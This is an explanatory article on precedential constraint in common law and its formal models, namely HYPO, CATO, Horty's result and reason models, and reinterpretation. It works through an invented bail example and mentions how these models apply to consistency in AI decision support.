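# Precedential constraint in case-based reasoning and its use in AI decision support

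## Precedent, factors and cases

Precedential constraint is the limit that past cases place on how a court may decide a new one. It is central to common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, where whole areas of law, including contract and trusts, grew out of judges' decisions rather than statutes. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about how the constraint works. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built computer models of reasoning with past cases. The philosopher John Horty expressed one part of that reasoning as a short formal rule, the result model, and much of the later formal work extends it.

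### Following and distinguishing

Lawyers call the doctrine behind precedential constraint *stare decisis*, "standing by things decided". Under it, a past decision is part of the law, and a court has to respect it even if the court now believes it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* contrasts this with the way people treat their own past choices, which they normally feel free to reconsider and take as a rough guide at most.

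How strictly a precedent binds depends on the court. In the United States, a decision of a federal court of appeals binds the federal judges of its circuit, who cannot overrule it (remove its binding force). Appeal courts must usually follow their own earlier decisions too, but they can overrule them in some circumstances, such as when a decision was plainly wrong. Lower courts' decisions generally do not bind higher courts.

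A precedent governs only later cases whose facts are the same in the respects that matter. No two disputes are identical, so much depends on which respects matter. In the encyclopedia's example, a trustee, who holds property on behalf of another person (the beneficiary), wrongfully gives some of it away. The recipient paid nothing, but acted in good faith and did not know the gift was wrongful. The beneficiary sues, and the court rules that anyone who receives trust property through a breach of trust without paying for it must give it back. This ruling is the *ratio decidendi* of the case, the part that binds later courts. The judge's other remarks are *obiter dicta* and do not bind them.

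Suppose that a second recipient, who also paid nothing, has used the property as security for a loan. Her case falls under the ruling, yet the later court may still let her keep the property because she relied on the gift and would now be worse off without it. This is called distinguishing, which means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs from it in a relevant way. The court in effect replaces the old ruling with a narrower one. The new ruling must keep all the conditions of the old one and only add to them, and it must still give the old result on the old facts. The second recipient therefore cannot win merely because she acted in good faith. The first recipient also acted in good faith, so a court that relied on it now would imply that the first court had decided wrongly.

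Courts at every level can distinguish precedents. The English Court of Appeal cannot overrule the country's highest court, but it can distinguish that court's decisions. Precedent therefore imposes a duty to follow or distinguish, which has puzzled legal theorists. Every dispute brings new facts, so if a court can avoid following a ruling by finding a suitable new fact, it is not obvious what the ruling still forbids.

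Some theorists hold that a precedent lays down a rule, much as a statute does. This view fits badly with the practice of distinguishing, because it implies that lower courts may rewrite the rules of higher ones. Distinguishing also undercuts the usual reason for having a rule, which is to treat a class of cases alike despite their individual differences. Other theorists hold that later courts are bound by the principles that justify the earlier decision, so a court may distinguish any case those principles do not reach. But courts also distinguish cases that the principles do reach, when weightier considerations favor a different outcome.

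Grant Lamond, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, takes a precedent to be a decision on the balance of reasons in one particular set of facts. Later courts must treat that balance as correctly struck. Facts the earlier court already weighed cannot justify a different result, but new ones can. A court that dislikes the precedent might therefore seize on any difference, such as that the new dispute concerns land and the old one concerned goods. Lamond answers that the difference must itself strengthen the case against the earlier result; if land raises no special considerations, the court has to follow the precedent. This assumes that judges can compare the strength of reasons across cases, which some theorists doubt. Of the available views, Lamond's is closest to the formal models, which need little more than a list of reasons, the side each reason favours, and a record of which reasons prevailed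 over which.

### HYPO and CATO

Such a list is hard to draw up because the same fact can be described more or less generally. In one Scottish case, the court held that a manufacturer could be liable for a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it. Later courts could treat the bottle as a beverage, a consumable, or any article that injures people when its maker is careless. Lawyers argue about the right level of description in each case, but someone has to choose it beforehand for a computer program.

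The first influential program to work this way was HYPO, which Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed at the University of Massachusetts for US trade secret law, the law that protects a business's valuable confidential information against misuse. Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, show it at work on the facts of a real dispute. Crown Industries made a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and accused a rival, Kawneer, of misappropriating its secrets. Crown had itself disclosed information about the device to outsiders. HYPO searches its stored cases for those that share the most legally important aspects with the new one, and then lays out an argument in three steps:

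1. For Kawneer, it cites *Midland-Ross*, in which the defendant won after the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders.
2. For Crown, it distinguishes *Midland-Ross*, where the plaintiff had told 100 outsiders and Crown only a handful (five in the paper's text, seven in the printed argument). It adds *Data General*, which the plaintiff won despite 6,000 disclosures.
3. For Kawneer again, it distinguishes *Data General*, because the outsiders there had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not.

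HYPO also varies the facts. If the outsiders had promised Crown confidentiality, *Data General* would be the closest precedent and Crown's position would be much stronger. The court in the real dispute also relied on *Midland-Ross* and rejected Crown's claim.

HYPO does not decide which side wins. Prakken observes in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that HYPO and its successor CATO generate the debates that good lawyers might have, but leave open when a body of precedents forces a decision and when it merely allows one. Horty's work addresses that question.

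CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley built to teach law students to argue from cases, covers the same field of law as HYPO but describes its cases more simply. Where HYPO recorded how many outsiders had learned the secret, CATO records only whether the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. Such yes-or-no features are called factors, and *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists all 26 of them, thirteen for each side. Factors that favor the plaintiff include having taken security measures (F6 in CATO's numbering) and the defendant's use of deception (F26). One that favors the defendant is that others could work out the secret by taking the product apart (F16). CATO also arranges its factors in a hierarchy, with broader legal questions at the top.

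In CATO, Crown's dispute would contain the factor for disclosure to outsiders (F10, which favors the defendant). *Data General* would contain F10 too, but also the factor for disclosures under a duty of confidence (F12, which favors the plaintiff). Representing the cases this way would therefore preserve the distinction in HYPO's third step, but not the contrast between disclosure to a handful of outsiders and disclosure to 100.

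When cases are described by factors, a lawyer can distinguish a precedent by comparing its factors with those of the new case. The lawyer can point to a factor in the new case that the precedent lacked and that supports the opposite outcome, or to a factor that supported the winner of the precedent and is missing from the new case.

### Definitions and notation

A factor is a legally relevant fact pattern, present or absent in a case, that favours one side. The basic models fix this side, called the factor's direction, in advance. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), which uses CATO's list to study the internal signals of language models, also describes factors as defeasible, meaning that they count for a side without guaranteeing that it wins. The definitions can draw fine distinctions. For example, F16 applies if someone *could* obtain the information by reverse engineering, and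 F25 applies if the defendant actually did so.

The absence of a factor does not normally favour the other side. Where CATO's designers thought that it should, they added a second factor favouring that side. Bench-Capon finds only one such pair, security measures (for the plaintiff) and no security measures (for the defendant). A case may still contain neither, if the plaintiff took some precautions but not enough to count in its favour. People can also make mistakes when deciding which factors a judgment contains, and Bench-Capon warns readers not to rely in court on the factors that he assigned to real cases.

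A fact situation, written *F*, is the set of factors present in a dispute before anyone has decided it. If *s* is one of the two sides, *o* is the other. *F*ₛ is the set of factors in *F* that favour *s*, and *F*ₒ is the set of those that favour *o*.

A precedent is a fact situation together with its outcome and, in some models, the reason the court gave. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) writes it as a triple, here (*F*, *R*, *s*), where *F* is the fact situation, *s* is the side that won, and *R* is the reason, which consists of the factors in *F*ₛ that the judge considered sufficient for the outcome, given all the factors favouring the other side. A case base is the set of precedents against which one compares a new case.

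In models of precedential constraint, every decided case in the case base is a precedent. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for a decision that settles a disputed point of law. Most lawsuits don't settle one, because they depend on what happened rather than on the law.

The basic models also assume that the court knows whether each factor applies, so they treat any factor not in *F* as absent, although in practice nobody may have checked. Van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, gives the example of a defendant whose list of factors does not include "married". He may be single, or the court may not know whether he is married.

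The same question of constraint arises for software, because a machine-learning system generalises from past examples with known outcomes, which van Woerkom and others compare to a court's use of precedents. One can therefore treat the system's training data as a case base. One can also treat its own past decisions as the case base and ask whether its new decisions are consistent with them.

### A bail example

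Van Woerkom illustrates the models with bail decisions, and the following invented example uses the same setting. A judge must decide whether to release a defendant until trial or detain them, so the two sides are release and detention instead of plaintiff and defendant. Only five factors matter.

Three favour release:

- T: the defendant has ties to the community.
- J: the defendant has a steady job.
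- A: the defendant attended every earlier hearing.

Two favour detention:

- P: the defendant has a previous conviction.
- V: a second charge is pending against the defendant.

The case base holds a single decision, Precedent 1. The defendant had ties to the community (T), a steady job (J) and a previous conviction (P). The judge ordered release because, in the judge's view, the ties to the community were enough to outweigh the conviction. In the notation, Precedent 1 is ({T, J, P}, {T}, release). T and J are factors for release, and P is the only factor for detention. The judge's reason, {T}, leaves out J, although J also favored release.

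Three new defendants now come before the court:

| Case | Factors for release | Factors for detention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 | T, J | P | release, for reason T |
| {T, J, A, P} | T, J, A | P | open |
| {T, P} | T | P | open |
| {T, J, P, V} | T, J | P, V | open |

Each new case differs from Precedent 1 by one factor. The defendant in {T, J, A, P} has all the factors the first defendant had, plus a perfect attendance record. The defendant in {T, P} has no steady job, and the one in {T, J, P, V} faces a second charge. All three have ties to the community, which the first judge named as the decisive factor, and a previous conviction, which the first judge found too weak to justify detention.

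A new judge might want to detain any of them. Whether Precedent 1 allows this depends on whether only its facts and outcome are binding, or its stated reason as well.

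## The result model of precedent

In the result model, only the facts and outcome of a past case are binding, so a later judge can ignore the reason given in Precedent 1 and compare the defendants.

### When a precedent forces an outcome

A precedent forces its outcome in a new case if two conditions hold:

- The new case has every factor that favoured the winner of the precedent.
- The new case has no factor against that side that the precedent lacked.

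In the notation, a precedent (*F*, *R*, *s*) forces outcome *s* in a new fact situation *G* if

*F*ₛ ⊆ *G*ₛ and *G*ₒ ⊆ *F*ₒ,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". A case base forces an outcome if at least one of its precedents does. The court's reason, *R*, appears in neither condition.

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, builds the same definition from an ordering of cases by strength. If both inclusions hold, *G* is at least as strong as *F* for side *s*, and *F* is at least as strong as *G* for the other side. A court must decide for *s* whenever the new case is at least as strong for *s* as some case that *s* won. The ordering is partial, because for many pairs of cases neither is at least as strong as the other.

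Precedent 1 was ({T, J, P}, {T}, release). The three new defendants compare with it as follows:

| New case | Has both T and J? | Has a new factor for detention? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {T, J, A, P} | yes | no | release forced |
| {T, P} | no, J is missing | no | open |
| {T, J, P, V} | yes | yes, V | open |

The court must release the defendant with the perfect attendance record, because that record can only favor release. It may detain the defendant without a steady job, who lacks a factor that favored release in the precedent, and the defendant with a second charge, which is a new factor against release. These are the two ways to distinguish a precedent by its factors, and the result model forces the precedent's outcome exactly when neither is available.

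Five factors allow 32 fact situations. Precedent 1 forces release in four of them, namely in its own situation, in {T, J, A, P}, and in each of those two without the conviction. It leaves the other 28 open.

In Precedent 2, written ({T, P, V}, {P, V}, detention), a judge detained a defendant who had community ties, a conviction and a second charge, but no steady job. This precedent forces detention in {T, P, V} and {P, V}. The outcome for the defendant in {T, J, P, V} is still not forced, because the second charge distinguishes the case from Precedent 1 and the steady job distinguishes it from Precedent 2. Together, the two precedents force the outcome in six situations and leave both outcomes open in 26.

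### Why the model needs no weights

Suppose every judge gives each factor a positive weight and orders release if the factors for release outweigh the factors against it in total. The table shows two such judges. Judge X gives the most weight to a steady job (T = 1, J = 5, A = 1, P = 3, V = 4), while Judge Y gives the most weight to ties to the community (T = 5, J = 3, A = 1, P = 3, V = 3).

| Case | Judge X | Judge Y |
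|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1, {T, J, P} | 6 to 3, release | 8 to 3, release |
| Precedent 2, {T, P, V} | 1 to 7, detention | 5 to 6, detention |
| {T, J, A, P} | 7 to 3, release | 9 to 3, release |
| {T, P} | 1 to 3, detention | 5 to 3, release |
| {T, J, P, V} | 6 to 7, detention | 8 to 6, release |

Both judges agree with both precedents but disagree about the two open cases. They agree about {T, J, A, P}, as would any other judge who accepts Precedent 1, because if T and J together outweigh P, then T, J and A together also outweigh P, whatever the weights. The same result holds even if judges do not add weights, as long as an extra factor in a side's favour never hurts that side. Computer scientists call a classifier with this property monotone.

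The number of factors on each side does not matter in the result model. In {T, J, A, P, V} three factors favour release and two favour detention, but the second charge still leaves the case open. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) explain in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* that counting would be a mistake because one factor can easily outweigh several, and because whether a set of facts becomes one factor or several depends partly on the analyst.

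The result model therefore leaves the weighing of factors in an open case to the judge. Van Woerkom notes that one could use the model to assign outcomes to new cases, but that its purpose is to set a condition that any method of weighing should meet.

### Consistency

A case base is consistent if no precedent in it requires the opposite of what another decided. If a judge detains the defendant in {T, J, A, P}, where Precedent 1 forces release, the new decision makes the case base inconsistent.

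One could also define inconsistency more broadly, as the existence of any fact situation, decided or not, in which the case base forces both outcomes. This might seem to catch more conflicts, since two precedents could agree about each other's facts and clash over a dispute that nobody has yet brought to court. Van Woerkom proves that this cannot happen as long as the record of each precedent settles whether every factor was present. The proof takes three steps:

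1. Suppose that side *s* won a case with facts *F*, that side *o* won a case with facts *H*, and that these precedents force opposite outcomes in some situation *G*.
2. Since the first precedent forces *s* in *G*, *G* has all the *s*-factors of *F*. Since the second forces *o* in *G*, *G* has no *s*-factor that *H* lacks. So *F*ₛ ⊆ *G*ₛ ⊆ *H*ₛ. In the same way, *H*ₒ ⊆ *G*ₒ ⊆ *F*ₒ.
3. Leaving out *G* gives *F*ₛ ⊆ *H*ₛ and *H*ₒ ⊆ *F*ₒ. The case that *s* lost was therefore at least as strong for *s* as the case that *s* won, and the two precedents already contradict each other.

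Every inconsistency is thus a conflict between two precedents with opposite outcomes. Checking a case base with 60 decisions for release and 40 for detention takes at most 2,400 comparisons. A new decision can cause an inconsistency only if an existing precedent forces the opposite outcome. A court with a consistent case base can therefore always decide a new case without making the case base inconsistent.

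Because the result model checks consistency only between pairs of decisions, it accepts some sets of decisions that no system of added weights could produce. For example, three new decisions might be detention in {T, P}, detention in {J, V} and release in {T, J, P, V}. If judges added weights, the first two would mean that P outweighs T and V outweighs J, so P and V together would have to outweigh T and J, but the third decision implies the opposite. The result model accepts all three because no two of them conflict. Accepting them may be right, since ties to the community and a steady job could reassure a judge more in combination than their separate effects would suggest.

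### Alexander's objection and Horty's answer

Lawyers looked for the binding part of a case in its facts and outcome long before anyone compared cases by factors. In 1930 the jurist Arthur Goodhart argued that the *ratio decidendi* of a case depends on the facts the judge treated as material and the decision based on them. Mullins, following Horty, connects this view with the result model. In both, the judge's stated reasons may help later courts identify which facts mattered, but are not themselves binding. Gabriel Broughton also classes Edward Levi's 1949 work as a result model.

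The name "result model" comes from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who used it in 1989 for a view he rejected. His label also covered the view that later courts may narrow earlier rules, and Horty has since come to prefer "a fortiori model" for his own version. Alexander believes courts should follow the rules that earlier courts announced. He argued against the alternatives again in a 2007 essay with Emily Sherwin, which appeared in Spanish as Alexander and Sherwin (2010), *Los jueces como creadores de reglas*.

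Alexander and Sherwin agree that if results bind at all, they most plausibly do so a fortiori. A court would have to follow a precedent whenever the reasons for its outcome are at least as strong in the new case. They object that a court cannot compare the cases this way without a common measure of the weight of different facts.

If there is a common measure, they argue, the consequences are worse. Suppose courts could measure everything in units of benefit to society, and a court wrongly decides for the defendant when a decision for the plaintiff would have produced ten units more. From then on, defendants must win every case in which the balance favours the plaintiff by ten units or less. A mistake in an accident case would therefore settle unrelated contract disputes. If another court had correctly found for a plaintiff whose advantage was only one unit, courts would have to decide every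 case between one and ten units for both sides.

In 2004, Horty proposed comparing cases by their factors, an idea from artificial intelligence and law. If each factor is known to favour one side, a court can compare some pairs of cases by checking which factors they contain, without measuring the factors' weight. Other pairs cannot be compared. This also limits the effect of a wrong decision, because an accident case can control a contract dispute only if that dispute has all the factors that favoured the winner of the accident case. Horty accepted that conflicting precedents could still require both outcomes in some cases.

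Alexander and Sherwin had also worried about how earlier courts describe their cases. If an opinion recorded only that a driver was hurt in a car made by the defendant and that the defendant won, and later courts felt bound to reject every similar claim, this brief description would have the force of a sweeping rule. Horty replied that a description and a rule constrain later courts differently. Suppose that a plaintiff won with one fact in their favour and two against, and that the court announced a rule that the plaintiff wins whenever those three facts are present. In a later case with the same facts and one more against the plaintiff, the rule still applies, but the result model leaves the court free to decide for either side.

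Bram Roth formulated the same principle in 2003, at about the same time as Horty. According to van Woerkom, Roth described cases in a logical language and built on earlier theories of legal reasoning by Jaap Hage and Bart Verheij and by Prakken and Giovanni Sartor. Horty and Bench-Capon note that this earlier work also used precedents to justify a fortiori conclusions. Horty's version is notable for its brevity and its direct reply to a legal philosopher.

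### Does the model bind too little?

In a footnote, Alexander and Sherwin grant that Horty's inference seems correct. They object that it constrains courts very little, because a single new fact favouring the side that lost the precedent lets the court decide as it likes. Elsewhere in the essay, they give an example of how easily a court could find such a fact. A driver whose car had defective tyres loses a claim against the seller. Later, another driver sues after the same kind of accident, this time in an expensive car. The earlier opinion did not mention the first car's price, so a court that dislikes the precedent can treat price as a new fact and find for the second driver.

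In a factor-based model, the court can use the price to depart from the precedent only if price is on the list of factors. This resolves the example but doesn't settle who decides what belongs on the list. Alexander and Sherwin argue that a court cannot tell which facts are relevant without relying on a rule or principle, which the result model was meant to avoid. Horty's answer removes the need to measure strength, but it assumes that the relevant facts have already been identified.

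The number of factors also affects how much a precedent binds. CATO has thirteen factors for each side, which gives about 67 million possible combinations. Suppose a plaintiff won with three factors in their favour and two against. The precedent forces the outcome only if the new case has those three factors and none of the defendant's other eleven. That leaves 4,096 combinations, or one in 16,384. Real disputes are not spread evenly over the combinations, so the share of actual cases could be much higher. Still, each factor added to the list gives later courts another possible ground for distinguishing the precedent.

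A precedent binds more new cases when the winning side had fewer factors in its favour and more against it. If a judge had released a defendant with only community ties in their favour and both a conviction and a second charge against them, that decision would force release in every bail situation that includes community ties, which is 16 of the 32.

This freedom is sometimes welcome. In an example from Mullins, an airline refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile, and a court finds no discrimination because the animal posed a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was on a leash or in a cage. The next passenger has a dog that poses such a risk and is also on a leash or in a cage, but it is an assistance animal. This new factor leaves the court free to rule for the passenger, and few people would want the crocodile case to prevent that.

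The freedom that a missing factor gives a later court is harder to defend. The case {T, P} has no new factor favoring detention, and the first judge said that the remaining factor was enough for release. Detaining this defendant would be consistent with the first judge's decision but would contradict the reason given for it. The reason model rules this out by making the court's stated reason binding.

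The best defence of the result model is that it describes the least any account of precedent should require: a court that accepts a past decision as correct must decide for the same side in any case with at least as much in that side's favour and nothing more against it. Alexander and Sherwin reject the model as a general account of precedent but do not dispute this inference. Mullins's work also supports the model. Courts sometimes avoid a precedent by rereading it so that its outcome depends on facts the first court never cited as reasons. Mullins shows that if they could do this without limit, the stated reasons would no longer bind anyone, and the remaining constraint would be exactly that of the result model.

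This minimum still depends on judges agreeing about which side each factor favours. A judge who thinks a steady job makes it easier for a defendant to pay for an escape would see more against release in {T, J, A, P} than in a case without the job.

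## The reason model of precedent

The reason model treats a court's stated reason as binding, along with the facts and outcome of its case. Horty (2011) introduced it in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* as a companion to the result model, building on Lamond's account of precedent. He wanted to explain how past decisions can limit later courts while leaving them some freedom in new circumstances.

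In Precedent 1, the judge released a defendant with community ties (T), a steady job (J) and a previous conviction (P), and gave the ties as the reason. Under the result model, the decision shows only that T and J together outweighed P, while under the reason model it shows that T alone did.

### Ranking reasons

A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. Each decision ranks some reasons above others. Write *U* < *V* if reason *V* outranks reason *U*. A precedent (*F*, *R*, *s*) gives *U* < *V* whenever

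*U* ⊆ *F*ₒ and *R* ⊆ *V*.

Here *U* can be any set of the losing side's factors in the case, and *V* can be any set of factors for the winner that includes the judge's reason. *V* can include more than the reason because, as in the result model, an extra factor in a side's favour never hurts that side.

In Precedent 1, P was the only factor for detention and {T} was the reason for the decision. {P} therefore ranks below {T}, {T, J}, {T, A} and {T, J, A}, where A is perfect attendance at earlier hearings. {P} does not rank below {J}, because the judge did not say that a steady job (J) would have been enough.

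The ranking for a case base combines the rankings from all its precedents. The case base is inconsistent if, for some pair of reasons, both *U* < *V* and *V* < *U* hold. A court may decide a new case for one side on a particular reason if adding the decision keeps the case base consistent. The case base forces an outcome if no reason in the new case would let the court decide for the other side.

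The defendant in {T, P} has community ties and a conviction but no steady job. A judge could cite only the conviction to justify detention. That decision, ({T, P}, {P}, detention), would give {T} < {P}, but Precedent 1 gives {P} < {T}. The court must therefore release the defendant, whereas under the result model the case was open because the defendant has no steady job.

The defendant in {T, J, P, V} also faces a second charge (V). Detaining the defendant because of the conviction would again put {T} below {P}, which contradicts Precedent 1. Detaining the defendant because of the second charge would put {T}, {J} and {T, J} below {V}, which does not contradict Precedent 1 because that defendant faced no second charge. So the court may detain the defendant, but only for a reason that includes V, either alone or with P.

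Precedents can restrict the reasons for release in the same way. In Precedent 2, the judge detained a defendant with community ties for the reason {P, V}, which gives {T} < {P, V}. If the case base contains both precedents, a judge deciding {T, J, P, V} has these options:

| Outcome | Reason | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| release | {T} | no, contradicts Precedent 2 |
| release | {J} | yes |
| release | {T, J} | yes |
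| detention | {P} | no, contradicts Precedent 1 |
| detention | {V} | yes |
| detention | {P, V} | yes |

The judge can order either release or detention, but has to mention the job when ordering release and the second charge when ordering detention. The result model also allows either outcome, but does not limit how the judge explains the decision.

Precedent 1 now forces release in all eight situations that include T and exclude V, twice as many as in the result model. If the judge had cited both T and J, it would force release in only four. Citing fewer factors makes a precedent bind more cases. In the earlier example with CATO's factors, where the plaintiff won with three factors in their favour, citing just one of the three would make the precedent force the outcome in 16,384 combinations instead of 4,096.

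But a single new factor for the defendant still leaves the case open, so the reason model only partly answers Alexander and Sherwin's complaint. The model does require the court to rely on that factor openly. A judge who wants to avoid following a precedent because the second driver's car was expensive has to make the price part of the reason, where other judges and lawyers can criticise it.

### Translating between the two models

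Van Woerkom proves that each of the two models translates into the other, although their definitions look quite different. He first shows that every contradiction in the ranking comes from a conflict between two precedents. Suppose that (*F*, *R*, *s*) gives *U* < *V*, and that (*H*, *Q*, *o*), decided for the other side, gives *V* < *U*.

1. The decision for *s* implies that *R* ⊆ *V* and *U* ⊆ *F*ₒ.
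2. The decision for *o* implies that *Q* ⊆ *U* and *V* ⊆ *H*ₛ.
3. Together, these give *R* ⊆ *H*ₛ and *Q* ⊆ *F*ₒ.

A case base is inconsistent exactly when it contains two precedents in which each court's winning reason was also present in the other court's case, where it lost.

The translation deletes every factor that favoured the winner but was not part of the stated reason, so the reason-model precedent (*F*, *R*, *s*) becomes the result-model precedent (*F*ₒ ∪ *R*, *s*), where ∪ combines two sets. Precedent 1 becomes ({T, P}, release).

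In the result model, a decision for *s* on facts *F* conflicts with a decision for *o* on facts *H* if *F*ₛ ⊆ *H*ₛ and *H*ₒ ⊆ *F*ₒ. The deletions leave only *R* in *F*ₛ and only *Q* in *H*ₒ, so the test becomes *R* ⊆ *H*ₛ and *Q* ⊆ *F*ₒ, which is the same condition as in step 3. A case base is therefore consistent in the reason model exactly when its translation is consistent in the result model.

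The forced outcomes match too. In the result model, ({T, P}, release) forces release whenever T is present and V is absent, which covers the same eight situations as before. A new decision must also be translated before it is tested. Detention in {T, J, P, V} because of the conviction becomes detention in {T, J, P}, where the translated Precedent 1 forces release, but detention because of the second charge becomes detention in {T, J, V}, where the translated precedent does not force release.

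Van Woerkom's example concerns the risk that a convicted man will reoffend. He has a high-school diploma, is married and is over 21, which all suggest a low risk, while being male suggests a higher one. A court rates him low-risk because of his diploma and his age. The translation removes his marriage from the case, so the precedent requires a low rating for anyone over 21 who has a diploma and no criminal record, married or not.

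The translation also works in reverse. A result-model precedent behaves like a reason-model precedent whose reason lists every factor that favoured the winner.

Both models therefore use the same a fortiori inference, and the reason model is stricter only because of the deletions. Deleting J from Precedent 1 means treating the judge as having released a defendant with no steady job. The actual defendant had one, and the judge only implied that it made no difference. Whether to prefer the reason model depends largely on how far later courts should trust what a judge implies about a hypothetical case.

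Van Woerkom works mainly with the result model because it is easier to apply to AI. Training data usually record outcomes without any reasons.

### Strict rules and Lamond's reasons

If the first judge's reason were a strict rule, as in the approach Alexander defends, it would require release for every defendant with community ties, whatever else was true of them. The table compares this rule model with the other two when Precedent 1 is the only precedent.

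| New case | Result model | Reason model | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| {T, J, A, P} | release | release | release |
| {T, P} | open | release | release |
| {T, J, P, V} | open | open, but detention needs a reason that includes V | release |
| {J, A, P} | open | open | open |
| Situations forced, out of 32 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Under a strict rule, Precedent 2 would be a mistake, because the judge ordered detention even though the defendant had community ties. Supporters of the rule model can reply that the judge changed the rule. Mullins explains that they regard distinguishing as a kind of rule modification, and even as covert overruling. In the reason model, the judge left the earlier decision intact and added a judgment about a combination of factors that the first judge had not considered.

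A strict rule makes decisions easier to predict, which helps defendants and their lawyers. But it also means that an earlier ruling settles the case of a defendant with a second charge, even though the judge who made that ruling never considered one.

The reason model can still include rules. Horty writes the court's reason as a defeasible rule, such as "if the defendant has community ties, then normally release". A later court can decline to apply such a rule when a new factor outweighs it. Mullins leaves the rule out of his notation because the factors already determine which side the reason supports.

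Lamond argued in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that precedents create a special type of reason, rather than a rule, for deciding later cases one way. He puts much less weight on the court's wording than Horty does. In his view, courts rarely state a ratio expressly, and later courts usually construct it from the substance of the decision. He would therefore not assume that {T} is binding just because the first judge mentioned only T.

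### Outranking or excluding the other side's reasons

Some legal theorists, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, think that precedents exclude opposing reasons instead of outranking them. On this reading, Precedent 1 means that later judges may not use a previous conviction as a reason to detain a defendant who has community ties, however much the conviction matters.

The two readings allow the same decisions. In {T, P}, the judge must disregard the conviction, and since there is no other reason for detention, the defendant goes free. In {T, J, P, V}, Precedent 1 does not exclude the second charge, so the judge may rely on it. Two precedents conflict if each excludes the other's winning reason, which is the same condition van Woerkom derived from the rankings.

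English judges have sometimes complained that precedent obliged them to give rulings they thought were wrong, and the readings describe this situation differently. If precedents exclude reasons, a judge can still believe that the conviction outweighs the community ties but must ignore the conviction. If precedents rank reasons, the judge must follow the earlier court's ranking instead of their own.

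They also differ on whether courts may combine precedents. Suppose that, besides Precedent 1, one judge detained a defendant with {T, V} because of the second charge, and another released a defendant with {J, V} because of the steady job. The three decisions give {P} < {T}, {T} < {V} and {V} < {J}. If rankings can be chained, then {P} < {J}, and a court must release any defendant who has only a job and a conviction, even though no judge has compared those two factors.

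The reason model as defined above does not chain rankings, so it leaves this case open. Horty has doubts about adding chaining, because the rankings come from different judges and possibly none of them would accept the combined result. If precedents exclude reasons, chaining is even harder to justify. In one of Horty's examples, a colonel tells a soldier to ignore a major's orders because the major is drunk. The soldier then receives an order from a captain, who ranks below the major. The soldier would be mistaken to ignore the captain too.

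### Reinterpreting a precedent

A judge who wants to detain the defendant in {T, P} cannot distinguish Precedent 1, because the new case contains no new factor for detention. The judge might instead claim that the first defendant's job was essential to the decision, even though the first judge did not cite it. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. It changes the precedent from ({T, J, P}, {T}, release) to ({T, J, P}, {T, J}, release).

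Judges narrow precedents in practice. Under the old English doctrine of common employment, an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords, then the highest court, avoided the doctrine by reading earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity. In the extreme form of narrowing, called confining a case to its facts, the precedent governs only cases that share everything that supported its outcome.

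In Mullins's formal version, the facts and the outcome stay the same. The new reason must include every factor in the old one, and it can add only factors that were present in the original case. A later judge therefore could not claim that Precedent 1 depended on {T, A}, because the first defendant did not have a perfect attendance record.

Under these conditions, reinterpreting a precedent cannot make a consistent case base inconsistent, and a court must still reach any outcome that the result model requires. In the bail example, reinterpretation removes the ranking {P} < {T} but keeps {P} < {T, J}. The court may now detain the defendant in {T, P}, but must still release the one in {T, J, A, P}.

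If courts can reinterpret one precedent in this way, they can reinterpret the rest. Eventually, each stated reason would include every factor that favoured the winner, and by the translation above, the case base would force exactly the outcomes that the result model forces. Mullins calls this the collapse of the reason model into the result model. Llewellyn, a legal realist sceptical about how much rules control judges, had described this tactic decades earlier. Mullins thinks it appears to support Goodhart's view that only the material facts and the outcome bind.

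Treating the lack of a steady job as a factor for detention might avoid the problem, because a judge could then distinguish {T, P} in the ordinary way. But Mullins doubts that the absence of a factor always favours the other side, and Broughton has shown that a plausible way of adding such negative factors also makes the reason model collapse. Horty found a similar problem when factors come in degrees.

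### Can the reason model survive?

Horty answers that reinterpretation is not a legitimate way of distinguishing a precedent, because it implicitly overrules the earlier decision. If courts have no power to do it, the reason model does not collapse. Others are more tolerant. Lamond counts reinterpretation as a common form of distinguishing, and thinks that for most purposes it does not matter which term one uses. The American legal scholar Richard Re accepts narrow readings of ambiguous precedents, but regards a narrow reading of a clear one as partial overruling.

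Mullins agrees with Horty that reinterpretation is a form of overruling, because it removes a ranking and distinguishing does not. The judge who distinguished Precedent 1 in Precedent 2 added {T} < {P, V} and removed nothing, whereas a judge who reinterprets Precedent 1 removes {P} < {T} and adds nothing. Mullins also justifies the two practices differently. A court may distinguish a precedent because the earlier court had authority only over the facts before it. A court that reinterprets a precedent needs an additional power, because it overrides a judgment that the earlier court was entitled to make.

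But Mullins thinks Horty goes too far in treating reinterpretation as nothing more than overruling. Ordinary overruling would remove Precedent 1 and all its rankings from the case base, and the court could then detain even the defendant in {T, J, A, P}. Reinterpretation leaves in place the rankings that the facts and outcome support. Mullins therefore describes it as constrained overruling. He also argues that it is too common in appeal courts for a model of precedent to ignore.

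His defence of the reason model has three parts. The first limits who may reinterpret precedents. Since reinterpretation removes rankings, there is good reason to reserve it for courts that can also overrule. A bail judge bound by a higher court's decision would then have to release the defendant in {T, P}. Only courts near the top of the hierarchy could avoid that result, and the collapse would affect only them.

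He also argues that the result model cannot explain why courts reinterpret precedents. In the result model, Precedent 1 has no bearing on {T, P}, so a judge could order detention without mentioning it. In the reason model, the judge must either follow the precedent or give a new account of what it decided. This seems to describe courts' behavior accurately, but it does not show that the stated reason limits what a determined court can do.

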